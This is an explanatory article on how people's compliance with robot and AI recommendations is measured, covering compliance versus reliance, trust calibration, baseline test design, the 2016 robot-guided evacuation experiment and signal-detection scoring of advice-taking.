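# How operators' compliance with robot and AI recommendations is measured, and what drives it

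## What it means to follow a machine's recommendation

Compliance means doing what a robot, alarm or AI system recommends when one is free to refuse. Researchers have studied it in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, and more recently in work with robots and AI, because the good or harm that advice does depends largely on whether people follow it.

Suppose a drone flies ahead of a searcher in a damaged office building, and a message on the searcher's handset recommends checking the room at the end of the corridor next. The searcher might go there, wait, or go into a different room. An observer would probably score going to the recommended room as following the advice and anything else as ignoring it, but could be wrong in every case. A searcher who went to the room may already have been on the way there, one who waited may not have seen the message, and one who went elsewhere may have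 known that a colleague had just cleared the recommended room.

The searcher in this example is the operator, the person who receives a recommendation and decides what to do. The drone is the advisor. A recommendation is any output that points to a particular action, such as checking a room, shutting down an engine or ordering a blood test. An operator complies by taking the recommended action when they could have refused. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos et al., 2022) takes the possibility of refusal from social psychology and treats it as essential, so a searcher whose only open door leads to the recommended room does not comply by entering it. The compliance rate, which some sources call adherence, is the share of recommendations that operators follow.

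### When the alarm is silent

An advisor can also influence people by giving no signal. For example, a cockpit light may warn a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. When the light is on, the pilot can act against the ice or carry on flying. When it is off, the pilot can leave the carburettor alone or check it anyway. Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that responding to a warning and responding to its absence might be different kinds of behaviour, and he analysed the distinction more fully in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). He calls the response to a warning, whether true or false, compliance, and taking no action because there is no warning reliance.

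Compliance and reliance look different in practice. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe a compliant operator as one who quickly turns from the current task to the alarm and starts to respond. A reliant operator attends to other work and counts on the system to report any problem. A pilot could comply without relying, for instance by responding to every warning and still checking for ice between warnings. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) links compliance to trust in the system's signals, and reliance to trust that no signal means no problem. False alarms and missed events may damage these two kinds of trust separately. The two behaviours may not be fully separate, though, as Douer and Meyer call them only "somewhat independent".

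A compliance rate covers only the occasions when the advisor recommended something, so it leaves out reliance. If the searcher walks past a room because the drone did not mention it, the rate does not include that decision, even if someone was in the room.

Operators can follow a warning, or the absence of one, to varying degrees. In Douer and Meyer's model, the operator has independent evidence, such as a rough-sounding engine, and acts once that evidence passes a threshold. A warning should lower the threshold and silence should raise it, both by more when the alarm is more accurate. A pilot who keeps the same threshold whether the warning light is on or off is ignoring the light, while one who acts on weaker evidence when it comes on is using it, even if that pilot sometimes decides that there is no ice.

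*Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009), by Vashitz, Meyer and colleagues, adds two responses, spillover and reactance. Spillover is taking a necessary action although no reminder appeared. As Boos and colleagues report the definitions, people comply if they take a necessary action more often with the warning system than without it, and show reactance if they take it less often. These definitions describe rates over many decisions, so they cannot be used to determine whether a particular searcher went to a particular room because of the drone.

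Much of the newer literature on AI uses "reliance" more broadly, for any use of a system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In Meyer's vocabulary both concern compliance, and would more plainly be called over-compliance and under-compliance. Anyone comparing results across the two literatures has to check which sense a paper uses.

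### Trust is an attitude

Compliance and reliance are behaviors, while trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In their model, an operator's beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to follow the machine, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

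Operators who trust an automated system often don't use it. Lee and See give the case of operators who intend to use a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also follow advice for reasons other than trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that they may do so to save time, reduce their workload or avoid a risk, and Raees and Papangelis note that someone may have to depend on a system they do not much trust.

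Some researchers nevertheless treat compliance as a form of trust. Boos and colleagues describe it as trusting behaviour, and Meyer first presented compliance and reliance as two dimensions of trust in warnings. Lee and See object that this mixes the effect of trust with the effects of workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence. Their objection seems decisive for measurement, because if compliance were trust, a searcher too busy to look at the handset would count as distrustful.

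Lee and See think trust should match what the system can do, which they call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that it changes substantially when the system's capability changes substantially, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments. A searcher with specific trust might accept the drone's floor plan, doubt its heat readings near a fire, and doubt them less once the fire is out. Specificity can extend to the individual answers a system gives. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision-making, gives the example of a system that distinguishes friendly soldiers from enemies, where reliance on the answer "friendly" needs to be studied separately from reliance on "unknown".

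### Misuse and disuse

A 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley gave the two ways of getting this wrong their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, in the broad sense of reliance, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how people will then perform, which can encourage both misuse and disuse. Lee and See connect these terms to trust, arguing that overtrust can lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. As an example of misuse, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite some paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

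Misuse and disuse each cover two mistakes, depending on whether the advisor recommended something or made no recommendation. The *Royal Majesty* case looks more like over-reliance in Meyer's narrow sense than over-compliance, because the crew failed to step in. The literature on automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other information, makes the same division. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises it as a distinction between errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the aid did not flag.

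| Advisor's output | Operator acts | Operator does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | Justified compliance | Under-compliance (disuse) |
| Wrong recommendation | Over-compliance (misuse, error of commission) | Justified refusal |
| Silence, and no problem exists | Under-reliance (disuse), such as a needless check | Justified reliance |
| Silence, but a problem exists | Operator catches the problem unaided | Over-reliance (misuse, error of omission) |

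Before scoring operators, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge a recommendation as correct by the information available at the time or by the outcome. If a drone recommends searching the room most likely to hold a survivor and the room turns out to be empty, the recommendation was correct by the first standard but not by the second.

Algorithm aversion, the counterpart of automation bias, is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when the same advice from a person would be acceptable. Both terms describe dispositions that might explain an operator's behaviour. Log files record only the behaviour, so over-compliance and under-compliance are safer labels for it. For example, a searcher who does not act on one correct message may be averse to algorithms or may not have seen it.

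### Noticing, understanding and choosing

Boos and colleagues built their framework to separate such explanations. It starts with a cue from a robot, which can be a sound, a movement or a text display, and divides the person's response into three steps: perception, comprehension and the selection of an action. Only someone who has noticed the cue and understood it as intended can comply with it or refuse it. Anyone else may do what the robot asked, or the opposite, only by coincidence.

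A problem at any of these steps can keep a searcher from reaching the recommended room. A noisy generator may drown out the handset's beep. The searcher may receive the message clearly but misunderstand which of two corridors it means. Or the searcher may understand the message and decide against following it. Each case is recorded as an unvisited room, but the remedies differ. Boos and colleagues suggest using another sensory channel or a stronger signal when people miss a cue, and more explicit wording when they misunderstand it. A louder cue is unlikely to help when people notice and understand it but still do not follow it.

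An observer who records only where searchers go can badly misjudge how often they choose to follow the drone. Suppose the drone sends 100 messages, of which searchers notice 80 and correctly understand 60. They choose to follow 54 of those 60 and refuse 6. They miss or misunderstand the other 40, but happen to go to the right room in 10 of those cases. The observer would report a compliance rate of 64% and 36 refusals, even though searchers followed 90% of the messages they understood and 30 of the 36 apparent refusals were failures of communication.

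The share of people who match a recommendation by coincidence depends on the situation. Boos and colleagues propose an even split between people who act in line with a cue and people who do not, if nobody notices or understands the cue and it provokes no feelings. This may be reasonable at a narrow passage, one of their examples, where a person either gives way to the robot or does not. With five doors to choose from, far fewer than half would pick the recommended one by chance, and with a single obvious door nearly everyone would. An evaluator therefore needs a no-advice baseline, which measures what comparable operators do in the same situation without a recommendation.

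In psychology, "reactance" means the motivation to restore a freedom that seems under threat, and researchers assess it by asking about anger and negative thoughts. The behavioural part of Boos and colleagues' framework instead counts any contrary action by a person who noticed and understood the cue. That would include the searcher who knows that a colleague has just cleared the room. "Refusal" is therefore a better word unless researchers have asked people about their feelings. Boos and colleagues accept that people can decline without anger or negative thoughts, and they recommend interviews where possible. In field studies, where researchers cannot question everyone, they suggest interviewing a sample to estimate how often people notice and understand the cue.

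### Why a high compliance rate is not the goal

The framework does not distinguish right cues from wrong ones, and its design advice is meant to make compliance as likely as possible. That advice suits a delivery robot that needs someone to step aside, but not an advisor that can send people to the wrong place.

A drone with a reliability of 80% makes correct recommendations 80% of the time. If it makes 100 recommendations, one searcher might follow only the 80 correct ones and make no mistakes. Another might also follow 80, but choose them without regard to whether they are correct. This searcher follows 64 correct and 16 incorrect recommendations and ignores the other 16 correct ones, making 32 mistakes. Both searchers have a compliance rate of 80%. A third searcher, who follows every recommendation, has a compliance rate of 100% and makes 20 mistakes.

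According to *Explain To Decide*, research on advice used to aim at getting people to follow more of it, but the aim changed as imperfect AI advisors came into wider use. Drawing on earlier work, Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only for telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. A low compliance rate is no better a target than a high one, because an operator who rejects every recommendation avoids all of the advisor's errors but also loses all of its help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test must measure both how well people catch an AI system's errors and how well they leave its correct output alone.

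People need relevant information to tell good advice from bad. Douer and Meyer warn that a person may be unable to supervise a system whose abilities greatly exceed their own. A searcher who cannot see past the next door, for example, has little basis for overruling a drone that can. The consequences of wrongly following or wrongly rejecting advice also matter. Checking an empty room may take a minute, but someone may die if the searcher skips an occupied one, so the searcher could be right to follow a drone that is wrong more often than not.

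## Designing a test that separates compliance from agreement

A compliance rate includes people who would have done the same without the advice. To measure how many people the advice persuaded, an evaluator has to design the test for that purpose, starting with the task.

### A free choice with something at stake

Operators must be free to refuse and know that they are. In a search exercise, the building needs several open rooms, and the instructor should tell searchers beforehand that they may go wherever they like. If the instructor says that the drone will guide them, some will assume that following it is part of the job.

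Participants should risk a penalty both when they follow a recommendation and when they refuse it. A searcher can follow every recommendation without thinking if visiting an empty room has no penalty, and has little reason to consider the recommendations if missing a casualty has none. An evaluator could deduct a minute of search time for each empty room visited and some points for each missed casualty. Performance-based pay can serve the same purpose. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, had people guard computer servers with the help of patrolling robots, and advertised a payment of $10 to $15 depending on performance.

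### The no-advice baseline

Suppose 30% of searchers go to a particular room without advice, and 70% of a comparable group go there when the drone recommends it. The compliance rate is 70%, but the advice raised the share by only 40 percentage points. Of every 100 searchers, 70 would not have gone on their own, and the recommendation changed the decisions of 40 of those 70, or 57%. In general, if a share *b* goes without advice and a share *c* goes with it, the advice changed the decisions of (*c* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) of the people who would not otherwise have gone.

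This formula assumes that the advice deterred no one. Some searchers may dislike taking orders from a drone and avoid a room they would otherwise have checked. If the recommendation put off 10 of the 30 who would have gone anyway, it must have persuaded 50 of the other 70, or 71%, to reach the same total. So 57% is the lowest figure that fits the data. The 40 points are a net change, and comparing two groups cannot show how many people the advice persuaded and how many it deterred.

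The most direct way to get a baseline is to decide at random which operators receive a recommendation. The same people can also do the task both with and without one. In an early study, *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard gave 15 volunteers seven virtual evacuation scenarios each, one of them without a robot. Reusing the same people takes fewer volunteers, but they learn as they go, so the order of the scenarios should vary.

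Removing the robot from the baseline group takes away more than its advice, since a robot can also distract people, reassure them or block a corridor. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality crisis in which the baseline group has a robot too. When the shooting starts, that robot announces that there is an emergency and that it will power down, and then does nothing.

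Small groups give a very rough baseline. With 20 searchers in each group, the 40-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 28 points, and with 100 in each it would still be about 13. It also helps to recommend choices that few people would make unprompted. If 95% of searchers would choose a room anyway, advice can add at most 5 points, so a compliance rate of 97% is little evidence of influence.

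### Wrong recommendations that people can recognise

If every recommendation in a test is correct, a discerning operator and one who follows everything get the same score. The test therefore needs some deliberately wrong recommendations, and these need their own baseline because operators often have some idea of the right answer.

Suppose that, without advice, 50 of every 100 searchers would go to the right room and 10 would go to a particular wrong one. When the drone recommends the right room, 75 go there, and when it recommends the wrong one, 55 do. If the advice deterred no one, it persuaded half of the remaining searchers in both cases: 25 of 50 for the right room and 45 of 90 for the wrong one. The compliance rates then differ only because more searchers would have gone to the right room anyway, not because searchers resisted the bad advice.

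Operators also need a fair chance to notice an error. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes putting people in virtual mazes with guide robots, some of them designed to fail. In pilot runs, some robots went round in loops, one searched everywhere except where the exit was, and one kept hitting a wall just short of the exit. Participants took too long to realise that these robots had failed, or never did, and some followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The researchers kept two failures that were easier to recognise, a robot that took a roundabout route to the exit and one that stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Without such a pilot, an evaluator may record over-compliance when operators had no sign that anything was wrong.

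### A believable risk

People may follow a robot in a game but not in a fire, or the reverse. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that emergencies trigger fight-or-flight responses, which strongly influence decisions. Wagner adds that a sham emergency triggers them only if people believe they may be in danger. Creating that belief is hard because volunteers know they are in an experiment and an ethics board has to accept the scenario. Word that the alarm is fake can also spread quickly at a university, so Wagner advises running such an experiment over only a few days and nights.

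Financial incentives are easier to arrange, but money may not be what participants care about. In one version of the maze experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus by finding the exit within 30 seconds, after which the bonus shrank to zero by 90 seconds. When asked what motivated them most, 55 people chose money, 25 chose time and 24 chose fun, and someone exploring a maze for fun loses very little by following a bad guide.

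### Asking for reasons

Participants in the mazes could answer that they had trusted the robot, that they had not, or that trust was not involved in their decision. The researchers added the third answer because some people in pilot studies thought that answering no meant they actively distrusted the robot. A question about trust can still be leading. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of an influential 2016 evacuation experiment, whose researchers asked participants whether their decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it.

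The evaluator should start with an open question, such as "Why did you go there?", and can then ask whether the operator noticed and understood the message, believed the danger was real and felt free to go elsewhere. The evaluator should also check the answers against behaviour, because Wagner reports that recordings of people's movements often conflict with what they say they did.

### The 2016 evacuation experiment

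Weerawardhana and colleagues criticise the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them the study's true purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice.

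While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, a machine filled the hallway they had come in through with smoke, which set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Another 16 took part in exploratory conditions with other kinds of failure. In some cases, the robot stopped moving before the emergency, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. Five people who had seen this still followed it, according to Computerworld. In another condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Two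 people followed it. Robinette, Li and colleagues report that the majority did not leave the way they had come in, but this would also be true of anyone who waited.

Press reports often give a different total, which comes from Robinette. He told R&D World, for *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left through the marked exit. The two figures are compatible because his total includes the exploratory conditions as well as the main experiment.

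| Part of the experiment | Volunteers | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploratory conditions | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The combined rate of 88% is not very useful because it mixes responses to a robot that pointed to a real exit with responses to one that pointed to a dark room. Mental Floss wrongly gave the result as 26 out of 30, and Computerworld wrongly reported that all 26 had seen the robot enter the wrong room.

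All 42 volunteers met a robot, so the experiment had no baseline for measuring how much the robot changed what people did. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits in favour of a familiar entrance, which suggests that few would have chosen the back exit unprompted. However, the smoke was in the hallway that led to the entrance, and some people might have headed away from the smoke without any robot.

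It is also doubtful that the robot's advice in the main experiment was wrong. The back exit was real, and, as Gizmodo pointed out, people may have assumed the robot would choose the best exit, for instance because the fire was near the entrance. Following the robot to the dark room is a much clearer case of over-compliance, but only some of the 16 exploratory volunteers faced that choice.

The claim that earlier mistakes made no difference is based on 13 people, which is enough to rule out a large effect but not a modest one. If such mistakes led 15% of people to refuse, a group of 13 would still contain no refusals about one time in eight.

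### Why erring robots lost followers in virtual mazes

Robinette, Howard and Wagner had found a large effect in their maze experiments, which they ran before the 2016 experiment although the paper came out later. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot's performance, good or bad, was the same in both rounds, but participants did not know it would be.

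In the bonus version, with 106 participants, 85% chose the robot in the first round. Of those who used it, 25 of 30 chose it again after it went straight to the exit, and 42 of 60 did so after it took a roundabout route or stopped in the wrong place, a difference that could easily be chance. The second version, with 129 participants, replaced the bonus with a simulated emergency in which people "survived" only by getting out within 60 seconds. Only 70% chose the robot in the first round. In the second round, 29 of 30 chose it again after it had guided them well, compared with about half after it had guided them badly.

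The same failures reduced compliance with the robot more when participants imagined that their lives were at stake than when money was at stake. The researchers conclude that money is a poor substitute for danger, but they also changed the robot's appearance, the instructions and the time limit, so risk alone may not explain the difference.

After a failure, reported trust fell by 53% in both versions, but use of the robot fell by 30% in the first and 50% in the second. In the bonus version, 20 of the 42 people who went back to a bad robot did not say they trusted it, so going back was not a reliable sign of trust. Twelve of those 20 said they were curious.

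Chance cannot explain the gap in compliance between the simulated emergency and the smoke-filled hallway. If half of people abandoned a robot after a mistake, the odds that 13 in a row would follow it are about 1 in 8,000. Real smoke may have made people more willing to accept guidance, as Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The maze robot failed at the same task participants were about to repeat, while the physical robot made its mistakes during a calm walk to a conference room. Maze participants also had to decide in advance whether they wanted a robot, and the instructions told them that about half of people survived without one. Participants in the hallway had no such estimate, and the robot was already pointing in front of them.

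### Trust, politeness or obedience to the experiment

The 2016 researchers saw their result as overtrust. Wagner, one of them, said people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do, and the team suggested that under time pressure the robot may have become an "authority figure". The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Young university students may also trust technology more than other people do.

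A demand effect occurs when participants do something because they think the researcher wants it. This is a serious possibility here because the volunteers' first instruction was to follow the robot. A volunteer who opened the door and saw the robot waiting might have thought the instruction still applied.

One finding counts against a pure demand effect. The researchers report that they could stop people from following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency. Someone who was merely completing the experiment would have had little reason to care about those errors. However, this evidence comes from the small exploratory groups, and some people followed the robot despite its errors.

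Holbrook and colleagues designed their virtual-reality study to rule out the demand explanation. Participants first tour a peaceful building, where the robot reminds them that they can go anywhere and use any object. They explore for two minutes while the robot follows them, then lead it out through an exit of their choice. They also learn that any visible exit will take them to the next stage. In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a shooting starts. It then recommends hiding even though there are exits nearby, and finally tries to lead participants towards a distant exit near the gunman, although they have seen other people escape through closer ones. Participants who follow it there are unlikely to think that the simulation offers no alternative.

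Even when participants can explore freely, those who are sure that nothing can hurt them may follow a robot towards a gunman to see what happens. The researchers are adding suits that use electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt, so that participants have a reason to avoid them. A cheaper check is to ask people how real the danger seemed, before revealing the purpose of the test, and to compare those who believed in it with those who did not. Testing whether people follow the robot out of politeness would need another comparison, perhaps with an illuminated arrow that points to the same exit, since few people would feel rude ignoring an arrow.

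### What people say about why they would comply

Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people for their reasons without mentioning trust. They used three scenarios, each with an unfamiliar robot. In the first, a fire alarm sounds, and the robot says this is not a drill and asks the person to follow it to the assembly point. In the second, the robot asks for a driving licence or other identification. In the third, it says a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug that robot's internet cable.

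The researchers ran three studies. In the first, 46 people from a university watched videos of two robots, the partly human-shaped TIAGo and the Turtlebot, a box on wheels, and then explained in interviews what they would do. In the second, 50 people ranked assurances a robot might give, such as a success rate or a colleague's recommendation, so this study produced no compliance rate. In the third, another 50 people answered an online questionnaire about the same scenarios, then reconsidered their answers assuming that a specialist, such as a fire marshal, had deployed the robot. The table gives the share who said they would comply.

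| Scenario | Video of Turtlebot | Video of TIAGo | Questionnaire | Questionnaire, specialist deployed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot in a fire | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

Most people said they would follow a robot in a fire, but many of their reasons had little to do with trust. One wrote that "my only option is to follow", and another would rather take a chance on the robot than stay in a fire. In the video interviews, some people made sense of the robot's request by inventing a role for it, such as checking whether visitors were supposed to be there. Others compared it with robots from films or with their vacuum cleaner. Those who refused to hand over identification worried about what would happen to it.

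The researchers draw on Lee and See's view that trust involves a risky choice, so a person must feel both at risk and able to choose. They argue that people in the fire scenario feel at risk but may see no real choice. Unplugging a cable leaves people a choice but does not seem very risky. Only the request for identification involves both risk and choice, which makes it the best of the three scenarios for testing trust.

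This is a good argument against treating compliance in a fire as proof of trust, but it applies less directly to the 2016 experiment. The people in the questionnaire imagined an unfamiliar building with no obvious way out, whereas the 2016 volunteers had walked in through a marked exit a short time before. They could have left the same way, unless the smoke made that exit seem unusable. Evaluators can find this out by asking people whether they considered another route.

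The studies recorded what people said they would do, and the answers varied with the method. Depending on the robot, 66% or 88% of people who watched a video said they would unplug the cable when asked, but only 32% of those who filled in the questionnaire said so. The samples also differed, but such a wide gap suggests that none of these figures is a safe estimate of how many people would actually unplug a cable.

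The questionnaire also shows how a net change can hide deterrence. Learning that a specialist had deployed the robot raised the number willing to hand over identification from 13 to 19 out of 50, a net gain of 6. The researchers also report that this information persuaded more than 20% of the 37 who had refused, which would be at least 8 people. If both figures are right, at least 2 people who had first agreed then refused. Some participants were suspicious of the assurance, and one said "the robot could be lying".

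### Later studies, physical and virtual

No direct replication of the 2016 experiment appears to have been published by late 2026. The closest physical follow-up is *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023). A robot led each of 14 people to a room, where they read an article. Four minutes later, smoke alarms went off, and the robot gestured towards the door and set off for the more distant of two marked exits. Twelve of the 14 followed it, although they had come in through the nearer exit. The result supports the general finding that people follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit, but not the more surprising one that a robot's earlier mistakes do not matter, because this robot had made none. Again, all 14 people had a robot to follow.

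People have followed robots less often in virtual evacuations. In one that Wagner describes, 75% of people followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit, and 60% did so if it had made a mistake beforehand. Both figures exclude trials in which a crowd ran the other way, where far fewer people followed the robot. A drop of 15 percentage points is small enough that the 2016 experiment could have missed it. Wagner reports "mixed results" from his laboratory's attempts to confirm its virtual results with physical robots.

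Virtual reality may narrow the gap. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the simulated shooting seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical experiments, but their 2023 paper describes the method and does not report how often people followed the robot. Virtual reality would also be useful for studying questions that the 2016 experiment left open. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists three: people's prior attitudes towards automation, the cause of the emergency and how human the robot looks. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) used a virtual evacuation with 56 people to study how robots should get out of the way of people leaving, not whether people follow robots.

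The most direct recent comparison of a virtual and a physical task is the server-guarding study by Dallas and colleagues, in which robots sent an alert when they detected an intruder. Fourteen participants walked between real rooms, and another 14 did the same task in an on-screen replica. Trust scores and performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but a study this small could have missed a moderate difference.

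The two groups nevertheless reported using the robots in different ways. People in the real building mostly stayed in a monitoring room, and often wanted to see an intruder on camera even when a robot had sent an alert. People in the simulator patrolled more, and based their trust on whether the alerts had been accurate. An evaluator who relied on the simulator might therefore underestimate how often people check an alert before acting on it, even if both groups' answers to the trust questionnaires matched. Wagner recommends using simulations to explore many factors cheaply, then repeating the most promising comparisons with real robots in realistic conditions.

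## Scoring decisions to accept or reject advice

Evaluators can calculate a compliance rate from a log of recommendations and responses, but little else. If they also know which recommendations were correct, they can tell whether operators followed the right ones. They can tell whether the advice changed operators' minds if they asked operators for an answer before showing them the advice.

The table lists the usual scores and the records needed to calculate them. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1.

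| Score | Formula | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | recommendations followed ÷ recommendations given | Responses |
| Rate of following correct advice | correct recommendations followed ÷ correct recommendations given | Responses; which advice was correct |
| Over-compliance rate | wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations given | Responses; which advice was correct |
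| Sensitivity, *d′* | *z*(rate for correct advice) − *z*(rate for wrong advice) | Responses; which advice was correct |
| Criterion, *c* | −½ × [*z*(rate for correct advice) + *z*(rate for wrong advice)] | Responses; which advice was correct |
| Switch rate | first answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from it | First and final answers |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected by following correct advice ÷ wrong first answers that met correct advice | First and final answers; the right answers |
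| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | First and final answers; the right answers |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) | First and final numerical estimates |

### Two operators with the same compliance rate

Suppose a drone makes 100 recommendations, each to check a room or skip it, and 80 are correct. Two operators respond as follows.

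| | Operator one | Operator two |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 79 (99%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 5 (25%) |
| Compliance rate | 84% | 84% |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 80 | 94 |
| *d′* | 1.03 | 2.92 |
| *c* | −0.77 | −0.78 |

With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, so operator one was right 80 times and operator two 94 times. Operator one would have done just as well by always following the drone, because 8 of the operator's 16 rejections avoided a mistake and the other 8 caused one.

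With more than two options, an operator can rightly reject a recommendation and still choose the wrong option. If the drone recommends one of five rooms, and operators who reject a wrong room find the right one half the time, operator two is right about 87 times. Operator one is right 76 times, which is worse than always following the drone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) criticises researchers for treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing. Evaluators need to report both when a task has more than two options.

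### Signal detection: telling advice apart and leaning towards yes

If most advice is correct, operators can usually raise their share of appropriate decisions by following more advice of every kind. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised that share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations' effect on compliance did not measurably differ between correct and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart.

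Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well operators distinguish correct from wrong recommendations and how readily they accept recommendations. It assumes that each recommendation seems right to the operator to some degree, and that the operator accepts it if this impression passes a threshold. Correct recommendations make a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and is zero for someone who cannot tell correct advice from wrong. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative value means that the operator leans towards accepting.

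For operator one, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(60%) is 0.25, so *d′* is 1.03 and *c* is −0.77. For operator two, *z*(98.75%) is 2.24 and *z*(25%) is −0.67, so *d′* is 2.92 and *c* is −0.78. The two lean towards acceptance almost equally, and nearly all the difference between them is in how well they recognise wrong advice.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value of *c* is the natural logarithm of (share of wrong advice ÷ share of correct advice), divided by *d′*. For operator one this is −1.35, so this operator should refuse less often. Even with that threshold, operator one would make only about 82 right decisions. Training this operator to trust the drone more would therefore help very little, but better information about when the drone fails could help a lot.

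Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue for a similar separation. They would use "reliance" only for the probability of following the advice, and treat the difficulty of telling cases apart separately. They say the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions.

Sensitivity can mislead because it can be high even in an operator who never looked at the advice. An operator who ignores a drone's advice and judges 90% of rooms correctly will agree with 90% of its correct recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones, for a *d′* of 2.56. Researchers can tell that the drone contributed nothing only if they also measure the operator's accuracy without advice or record a first answer before the advice appears.

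A more common problem is that the test includes few wrong recommendations. A drone that is right 80% of the time makes about 5 mistakes in 25 recommendations. An operator who follows two of these instead of one doubles the over-compliance rate from 20% to 40%, and *d′* falls by about 0.6. Even operator two's 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 47%. If an operator follows none of the wrong advice, or all of the correct advice, the formula gives an infinite *d′*. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each number followed and 1 to each total, but with only five wrong recommendations, the result depends heavily on this correction.

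### Asking for an answer first

An evaluator can see whether advice changed someone's mind by asking for an answer, showing the advice and then asking again. Psychologists call this a judge–advisor system. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence like this.

The switch rate is how often people change their answer to match the advice when their first answer differed from it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it alongside the agreement fraction, which is the share of all final answers that match the advice and is in effect a compliance rate. The two measures can differ widely. If a searcher's first choice matches the drone's in 70 of 100 cases, and the searcher switches to the drone's choice in 12 of the other 30, the agreement fraction is 82% but the switch rate is 40%.

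The switch rate does not show whether people switched to right or wrong answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two measures for cases where the advice differs from a person's first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. The researchers exclude cases where the advice agrees with the first answer, because these do not show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement.

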